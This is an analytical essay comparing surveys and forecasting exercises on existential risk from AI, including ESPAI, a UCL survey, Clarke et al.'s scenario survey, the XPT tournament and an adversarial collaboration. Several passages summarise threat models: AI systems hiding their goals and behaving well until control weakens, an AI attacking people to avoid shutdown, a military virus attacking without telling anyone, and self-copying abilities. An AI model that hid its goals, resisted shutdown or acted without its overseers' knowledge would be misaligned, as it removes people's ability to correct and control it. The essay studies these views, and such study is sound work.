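| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
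| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |

"Existential risk" came sixteenth, with 3.4%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, describes this category as the fear that advanced AI will get out of control and threaten human existence. She says the result clearly corrects media hype about extinction, but adds that the figure gives an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

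That larger group was in a separate category, "alignment and control", which made up 4.0% of answers. Disempowerment made up 1.0%. An answer could be in up to three categories, so these figures may overlap, and together they cover between 4% and 8.4% of answers. At the upper end, fears about losing control of AI would be nearly as common as fears about misinformation.

Fears about how people use AI are also split across several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These fears are still much more common than existential risk when the categories for each are combined, so existential risk doesn't rank low just because it was split up.

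It's harder to tell how many of the 25% were thinking of a catastrophe. Karanam writes that few respondents gave specific examples, and that "misuse" can become a catch-all when nobody says who is misusing what. The example answer for the category is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. A researcher who most feared an engineered pandemic could easily have written "bad actors" and been put in the same category as someone worried about scams. The 3.4% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share who explicitly named existential risk, but it may leave out some who most fear a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI.

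Researchers' concerns also varied with their expectations about AI. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define AGI. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%). Neither survey published a closer link between what researchers expect and what they fear.

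### How both results could be true

A median extinction risk of 5% is compatible with a 3% share for existential risk, because the first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may reasonably worry more about misinformation that they expect to see next week.

The scenario ratings seem further from the UCL result, because more than 30% of the ESPAI respondents had at least substantial concern about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. However, respondents could express concern about any number of scenarios, and most did so for several. The six published shares total 429%, and the limits on the other five put the total for all eleven between about 600% and 700%. The average respondent therefore rated six or seven of the eleven scenarios as substantial or extreme concerns.

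Now suppose that 45% of researchers are seriously concerned about misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, which is possible given the published limits. Suppose also that they each have to name one worry, and choose at random among the six or seven that they rated highly. Then only about

45% ÷ 6.5 ≈ 7%

would name the catastrophe. The UCL respondents could also write about hype, privacy, bad regulation and many other things that weren't on the ESPAI list, so the share should be lower still. Real people don't choose their worst fear at random, of course. The calculation only shows that a scenario can seriously concern nearly half of a group and still be the top worry of very few people in it.

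A question that asks respondents to name one worry doesn't measure what they would rank second. If every respondent ranked existential risk second, behind some more immediate problem, nobody would name it.

The UCL team also gave their respondents a list of possible harms from a British public survey and asked them to tick the ones they expected. The top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. On the open question, only 4.0% of answers were about privacy and 0.9% about fraud. The same researchers answered both questions, so the difference must come from the questions themselves, as people will readily tick a problem they would not have thought to write down.

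The order of worries is fairly similar in the two surveys. Misinformation and harmful use by people rank high in both, and loss of control ranks lower. ESPAI's ratings don't suggest that extinction was researchers' main worry, although the survey is famous for its extinction figure.

### Two views of what to ask researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk, and argue that the survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about harm. An open question lets respondents choose the subject.

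This is a good argument for including an open question, but it's less convincing as a description of ESPAI. Half the respondents rated everyday harms and could add their own, and the published results show a great deal of disagreement. Researchers also still influence the results of an open question, because someone has to group the answers. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

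Grace defends such surveys in the AI Impacts FAQ by arguing that people have to guess about the future anyway. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully, for example, relies on a guess about the benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have guesses from many fairly well-informed people than from whoever is making the decision. She doesn't claim that the guesses are reliable, and says they are often more useful as a reason for more careful analysis than as exact numbers to act on.

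She also considers the UCL survey weaker in most relevant ways, despite its larger sample. Her main complaint is its response rate, which she puts at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, report 7.6% because they count everyone who started it. Counted the same way, ESPAI's rate is about 18%. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's rate is more than twice as high by either count, probably in part because it paid participants and the UCL team didn't.

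Grace also complained that the UCL team hadn't explained how they chose whom to invite, had apparently thrown out 20% of the completed surveys, and didn't seem to have tried to measure non-response bias. The 2026 paper explains how the team chose whom to invite, and that they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. It says little about non-response beyond acknowledging that people interested in the questions were probably more likely to answer.

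ESPAI has the stronger sample, but that explains little of why the results look so different. Even with a higher response rate, a question about people's single greatest worry would not measure how likely they think extinction is.

The UCL team's question does not fully support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. About half of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Many of those who named misuse may expect AI to become extremely powerful, but fear whoever controls it more than the AI itself.

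## Do AI safety specialists agree on how a catastrophe would happen?

The main finding of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was that AI safety specialists disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. They disagreed even though they study these scenarios professionally and know the arguments better than most AI researchers do. In August 2020, the questionnaire went to 135 specialists, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 answered.

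### Assuming the worst has happened

Clarke and his co-authors asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability that the cause was each of five scenarios or "other". An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so people might survive it.

This conditional format takes the total risk out of the comparison, which suits a group whose members disagreed so widely about it. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, and reports that individual estimates of the total risk ran from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. These were the six options for the cause:

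| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
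| War | Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic |
| Misuse | People intentionally use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The first scenario is named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the book describes many scenarios, and Clarke and his co-authors came to think the label was a mistake. The next two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Alexander's account of the influence-seeking scenario, AI systems with hidden goals behave well because that keeps them running and in control of resources. Then something weakens human control, and many of them switch to pursuing their real goals at once. He illustrates the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals with a robot policeman that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and responds by making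 it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.

### Similar averages, different opinions

The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. The means were also close, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". From these figures alone, the specialists seem to consider every cause about equally likely.

Most respondents thought some scenarios were much more likely than others, but they disagreed about which. Clarke and colleagues found that 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The group is a bit like Experts E, F and G, whose median estimates for the scenarios matched because each expert favoured a different one.

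Clarke and his co-authors also measured how far the answers were from the mean, on average. The distance was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points for all six options. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be about 17%. One camp would be 83 points above it and the other five 17 points below, for an average distance of

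1/6 × 83 + 5/6 × 17 ≈ 28 points.

On "Superintelligence", then, the specialists were almost halfway from perfect agreement to complete division.

The same figures put a rough limit on how much two specialists could overlap, in the sense used for Experts A and B, who shared 30% of their risk. For any option, the average gap between two randomly chosen respondents is at least as large as the average distance from the mean. These distances add up to at least 65 points or so across the six options, and every two points of difference remove one point of overlap. On average, two specialists would therefore share at most about two thirds of the probability, and possibly much less. (This assumes that everyone answered for every option, which they didn't, because the instructions told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.)

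Some of this disagreement may be guesswork. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers from 0 (random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die), and the median was 2. Someone who says 10% but could as easily have said 25% doesn't really disagree with a colleague who did say 25%. But people with no idea would presumably divide the probability fairly evenly across the scenarios, so guesswork is a poor explanation for answers of 70% or more. Asking the same people again a few months later would show how stable their opinions are.

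The specialists may have agreed more about broad categories. The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined 50%. Clarke and colleagues did not publish the spread of these combined answers, so respondents could have been split between people near 90% and people near 10%. But they found only weak correlations between scenarios, which is some evidence that the specialists were not divided into one group worried about misalignment and another worried about misuse. Alexander noticed a slight tendency for people to worry more about scenarios in their own field, with policy specialists somewhat more concerned about war and misuse. He estimated the difference from the graphs as about 15% versus 10%.

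Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had also lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", the classic scenario when many of them started. Clarke and his co-authors point out that respondents may have done so because they came to think something else would probably happen first, not because they found the scenario's premises less plausible.

Language models agree far more than the specialists did. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, and 221 gave loss of control in most runs. Their answers aren't independent, because the models were trained on much of the same text, probably including published expert surveys, and a view common in that text can appear in hundreds of models' answers.

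### Problems with the categories

Several respondents objected that the scenarios overlapped. The definitions prevented some double counting by excluding from "misuse" any case that belonged under "war". But two specialists who both expect a war over AI, in which one country deploys a military system that takes over the world, could still classify it differently, one as "war" and the other as "Superintelligence". Their answers would differ even though they expect the same events. Specialists who disagree could also give the same answer, for example if both choose "misuse" but one is thinking of a pandemic and the other of a permanent dictatorship.

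Clarke largely accepts the criticism in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021). He suspects that even people who were happy with the categories pictured each scenario somewhat differently. He calls such failures "silent" because the people running the survey don't notice them and average the answers anyway. More careful drafting might not have helped, since during testing one person would ask for a change and the next would ask to reverse it. Testers disagreed in this way about whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive.

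The published means may also reflect this overlap. They add up to somewhere between 100% and 115%, while consistent answers about separate causes would total exactly 100%. The one-hour rule could also explain the excess. Clarke notes that people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously, so leaving out everyone else could raise its average.

Another objection concerned the phrase "existential catastrophe due to AI", which Clarke and colleagues had defined as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this also covers catastrophes that happen because nobody built an AI that could have prevented them, such as a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have stopped.

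One of the researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Schuett guessed that few participants had thought of these cases and that they probably hadn't distorted the results much. He conceded that the issue had some relevance, because Daniel Filan, a respondent, had commented in the LessWrong discussion that he remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader complained that the two kinds of catastrophe call for opposite actions, such as stopping AI research or funding more of it. The reply was that humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was about what would go wrong, not what to do about it.

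That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a survey of causes is most useful when it separates causes with opposite remedies. The problem probably affects only one option. The "war" scenario covered only catastrophes that would not have happened without developments in AI, so a war that AI failed to prevent belonged under "other". This may have slightly inflated the 20% for "other". At least a few respondents also used "other" for variations on the three misaligned-AI scenarios, so the true share for misalignment may have been above half. Most of the remaining scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

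In *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), Clarke tried to improve the categories but was not fully satisfied with the result, and the problem is still open. Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute run *Solving the Right Problem*, a project to review the published threat models for existential risk from AI as a first step towards consensus among researchers. Its organisers say the field lacks a consolidated overview of these models.

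### Asking without a list

In hindsight, Clarke would have asked more open questions, and he suggests considering interviews or a Delphi study. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Takeover by a misaligned system was the most common answer. Seven people accepted this scenario to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean didn't raise every topic in every interview, so the other eight may have had views they weren't asked about. He also couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential safety organisation, so people who hold the classic takeover view may be underrepresented.

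The remaining answers varied widely. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, thought an AI could take over, but only because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that untrustworthy AI systems in banking and law would destroy trust in institutions, causing the economy to collapse. Filan imagined AI systems running their own economy and leaving humans something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

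Hadfield's scenario seems to fit only under "other" in the 2020 survey. Belrose's scenario might count as misuse if the rich deliberately shut everyone else out, but not if inequality simply grew. A confusing definition probably doesn't fully explain the large share for "other", because specialists who could answer freely also described dangers that weren't on the list.

### Bensinger's two questions

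In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Forty-four answered. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but they gave different causes.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
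| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | about 40% |

For the first question, respondents had to compare our future with one in which civilisation makes a huge technical effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 years. If AI systems would still go wrong despite that effort, the disaster counts only under the second question. A problem other than misalignment that has a technical solution counts only under the first.

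Answers to each question ranged from about 2% to more than 95%. They also depended heavily on where people worked. The mean answer to the second question was 80% among respondents from MIRI and 28% among those who named another employer.

Even that is surprisingly high next to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, in which the median for any existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse and war, was only 10%. As with the ESPAI questions about control, the narrower outcome received a higher estimate than the broader one that includes it. The two surveys had different respondents. About 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the earlier one. The answer formats may also have mattered. The 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger's asked for a probability directly.

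The comments are more informative than the averages, because at least four people who answered 50% to the second question explained what they meant.

Four respondents gave the same probability, to the percentage point, but had very different futures in mind. One thought that a lot depended on how people deploy AI, which they didn't count as technical research. Another included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy, so that the best it could do is mould them into something arbitrary. A third had counted futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and would have said about 15% on a narrower reading of the question. The fourth described AI that speeds up science enormously, with dangers ranging from malicious individuals to a happiness drug that everyone ends up taking.

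The comments also show that people who fear misalignment can disagree about whether more research would prevent it. One respondent gave 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 26% and 66%, because they worried that developers would apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems would lose out to more capable ones, or that no solution exists. But a third gave 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, because they thought a massive technical effort might also fix coordination failures, including ones that lead to nuclear war.

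With 44 respondents and so many interpretations, the averages are poor estimates of risk from misalignment. They do show that the term "misalignment" is too broad to identify what someone thinks will go wrong. Someone who expects developers to ignore a working solution has a different threat model from someone who expects nobody to find one, and would probably spend money differently.

### What AI safety leaders would fund

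In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

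The question didn't mention AI, so these figures aren't strictly estimates of AI risk. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but not always as the direct cause. One thought full extinction was hard to bring about and that most of the risk came from downstream effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third expected competition between companies and countries to produce a superintelligence that humans couldn't control.

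The organisers asked whether the community should spend more or less on several risks than it does now, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), but did not ask how probable each cause was. The clearest preference was for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Its mean score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

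Safety leaders' answers about where effort should go don't show that they now fear dictators more than misaligned AI. Someone who attributes 60% of the risk to misaligned AI and 30% to human takeover could sensibly ask for less work on misalignment if they thought the field devoted 85% of its effort to it and 5% to takeover. One respondent said their answers focused on which problems were most neglected. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, so this answer is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

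The result is still decent evidence that most of these leaders take AI-enabled human takeover seriously, since few people would want more money spent on a danger they considered almost impossible. The choice of which danger to prioritize also has practical consequences, because remedies for one can worsen another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties, which helps in some scenarios but is counterproductive if the main worry is concentration of power.

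Even the weaker inference applies only to the people at the summit. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, and had then recommended memos by prominent figures that argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees had upvoted those memos themselves, and that many had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The commenter also found the spending question ambiguous. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk meant less for another, while others may have assumed a growing one.

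The score for misaligned AI also hides a disagreement. People who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those with later forecasts leaned clearly towards less. The first group may think misalignment is more likely, or just more urgent.

We can't tell whether specialists have become more worried about human takeover since 2020, because Clarke and his co-authors didn't list it as a separate option. Anyone who feared a permanent dictatorship had to put it under "misuse" or "other", which also covered other scenarios. Repeating their question with human takeover as a separate option would give a much better answer than the spending preferences do.

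## Did a forecasting tournament find where experts and superforecasters part ways?

Most of the AI safety specialists answered their surveys once, without having to defend their views to anyone who disagreed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters argued with each other. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Debate barely brought the two groups' estimates on AI closer together. Avital Morris, who co-wrote a post on the institute's plans for future tournaments, reports that the organisers had expected estimates to converge.

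### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 59 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then formed teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Participants revised their own forecasts after debating and did not have to agree on a number. Each team wrote a summary of the arguments its members had made on both sides.

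The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters give their own estimate and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The people who predict the others best get the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons, to reward persuasion.

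Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to understand their opponents, but it measures how well they know other people's opinions, not how well they predict the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that some evidence links high scores to accuracy on short-run questions, but there is none yet for forecasts that span decades.

### Deaths, not causes

In the XPT, participants gave the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, and the probability that it would cause extinction, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. For extinction, AI had to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000".

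Neither question named a mechanism, and the tournament had no separate questions about misuse, disempowerment or authoritarian control. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently but most people survived, it wouldn't count as either outcome, and nor would a world in which machines made all the important decisions and kept humans comfortable. The XPT estimates therefore cover a narrower range of outcomes than those in the AI Impacts survey, which counted "permanent and severe disempowerment" alongside extinction. When a reader asked why the organisers had left such futures out, a member of the institute's staff guessed that deaths were easier to define.

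The teams' written reasons show that forecasters considered many routes to disaster, but not how much probability they gave to each. One team imagined a military programme that builds a self-improving computer virus to seize an enemy's control systems. The virus passes its test, then launches a real attack without telling anyone because it wants to prove itself. This scenario combines a reckless military, a misaligned system and a war, and the XPT counted all of it as AI risk. Other teams mentioned pathogens, nanobots and attacks on supply chains.

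### Similar proportions, different totals

The superforecasters' estimates were much lower than those of the AI experts. The table gives the medians, with a row under each group for extinction as a share of catastrophe. Hadshar reports that 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered. (The post's introduction gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which seems to swap the two figures.)

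| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the groups are fairly close on the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which the experts put at 25% and the superforecasters at 18%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. If the superforecasters kept their 2.13% estimate for catastrophe but adopted the experts' 25%, their extinction estimate would rise only to about 0.53%.

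These ratios compare medians from two questions, so they may not match what any individual believes, but they are still useful to compare with the superforecasters' ratios for other dangers. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, a ratio of under 2%. For engineered pathogens, which the organisers covered only in a survey after the tournament, the ratio is about 1%.

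So even the sceptical group thinks an AI catastrophe would be about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in near-extinction. One plausible reason is that a nuclear war eventually stops, while a hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors. Both groups seem to see AI as a different kind of threat from nuclear weapons.

The ratios for 2050 are much further apart, at 4% for superforecasters and 22% for experts. The experts' ratio hardly changes between 2050 and 2100, but the superforecasters' more than quadruples. Superforecasters may be thinking that AI disasters in the first half of the century would be fairly limited, and that AI could threaten the whole species only after that. For both outcomes, the relative gap between the groups also shrinks at later dates. The experts' extinction estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.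 The gap in percentage points grows because both groups' estimates rise.

Participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, less than a threefold difference. This gives limited reason to trust the low numbers, because the group included only five AI experts and the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting each other well. Hadshar suggests they may predict each other well because they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together for years.

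### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

The main tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the survey afterwards did. It asked participants to assume that AGI, roughly defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, had arisen by 2070. The table shows the medians for the 78 superforecasters and about 23 AI experts who answered, with their tournament forecasts in the top row.

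| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction if they assume AGI. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question was about "human extinction" without naming a cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same as their answer in the later survey. Some of them may have read the later question as covering every cause. If so, assuming AGI may have changed their estimate much less than the table suggests.

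The bottom two rows allow a safer comparison, because they differ only in the deadline. When the deadline is a hundred years later, the superforecasters' estimate triples, while the experts' rises by one point. The experts' estimate goes from six times the superforecasters' to a little over twice. Many superforecasters seem to expect the danger from AGI to take much longer to develop than the experts do.

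### The arguments

Several of the written reasons for low forecasts concerned the difficulty of killing everyone. Some argued that two million people live in the Sahara, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down remote tribes who pose no threat to it. One team compared these tribes to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. Others expected humans to fight back, governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, and militaries to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Some doubted that AI would become powerful enough in time, because earlier predictions had been too optimistic and current methods might need a breakthrough.

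Forecasters with higher risk estimates pointed to recent progress and the possibility that AI would improve itself very quickly. They thought people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that militaries would want AI to speed up their decisions. They suggested that an AI system might attack people to avoid being switched off, or kill them as a side effect of something else, in one suggested scenario by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting. Several of these forecasters also thought safety research was falling behind, and one team wrote that a single careless developer would be enough.

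The argument about remote populations can explain why someone would think extinction much less likely than catastrophe. It can't explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups have similar ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for 2100. The arguments about how soon AI will become powerful, and whether people would give it control or stop it in time, matter more because they affect both risks.

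### Months of debate

Karger and colleagues describe the result as large-scale disagreement and "minimal convergence of beliefs". Morris reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, including extinction from AI. They often agreed on short-run questions meant as early signs of danger, so those questions couldn't show who was right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so accuracy hasn't settled the disagreement either.

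The debate may have been too poor to change many minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and that it added little after the first couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. A reader of Hadshar's post passed on comments from the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which several other participants complained of low effort and one recalled a forecaster who expected fewer than a hundred people to be born in the whole future. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

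It's hard to tell from this whether the two sides would still have disagreed after discussing the question properly. The institute's next project was a better test of that.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

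The participants read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. As in the XPT, a permanent dictatorship over billions of people didn't count.

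| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the sceptics' arguments probably contributed little to this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

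The sides could also summarise each other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. This is decent evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement. But only 22 people took part, so it doesn't rule out that a different group would have done better.

### Looking for cruxes

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, or events that would change their minds, mostly ones that people could check by 2030. A strong crux is reasonably likely to happen and would change their minds a lot if it did.

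The Forecasting Research Institute gives an illustration. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, their estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The institute considers a question like this roughly 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group found a question that informative.

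The best crux for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models (then called ARC Evals), or a similar body would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive result would worry the sceptics, who were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less after years of progress without one. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

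This figure is an average over both possible answers, so it can be low even if one answer would resolve most of the disagreement. In the institute's illustration, the reassuring event would close more than three quarters of the gap to a sceptic at 1%, as long as the sceptic's own estimate didn't move, but it scores only 5 to 10%, largely because it probably won't happen. The institute also notes that a large disagreement is unlikely to have a single crux that would be expected to resolve most of it, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The effects of several cruxes can't simply be added up, because one demonstration of dangerous behaviour would make others more likely.

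The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' strongest ones were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Good news about alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views much. The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were not strong cruxes for either group, although people often argue about them.

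For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would see a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on other questions. Asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the sceptics gave a median forecast of 90% and the concerned participants 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

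The sceptics' figure for the next thousand years is 250 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group's is only double its 2100 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

But the question changed the outcome as well as the deadline. A sceptic who thinks AI will make people miserable in the 2700s and a concerned participant who expects extinction in the 2050s could both say 35%. The outcomes also combined misuse, misalignment and accidents, and the institute notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely. The long-run result is good evidence that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless, but weaker evidence that they picture the same disaster as the concerned group.

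The two sides may also agree more about what to do than their forecasts suggest. In the collaboration, one sceptic wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another wrote that the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%. Hadshar reports that when XPT participants divided an extra $10,000 or the time of a hundred new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI more than any other risk. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. They apparently thought AI was more neglected but nuclear war needed more money overall, which fits their higher estimate for nuclear catastrophe.

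### Why don't the estimates match?

In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' risk estimates differ for reasons that have almost nothing to do with whether powerful AI will arrive, because both groups put the chance of that by 2100 at about 90%. Even if every catastrophe required such AI, the concerned group's estimate would rise only from 20% to about 23% if they were certain it would arrive, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%.

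The groups disagreed far more about what would happen next. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. A reader pointed out that the question might cover people who willingly take advice from AI systems that serve them well, but this ambiguity can hardly explain a gap of about 400 years.

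The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. McCluskey guessed that about half of the XPT's disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. This guess seems compatible with the later result if people mostly differ about AI well beyond the human level.

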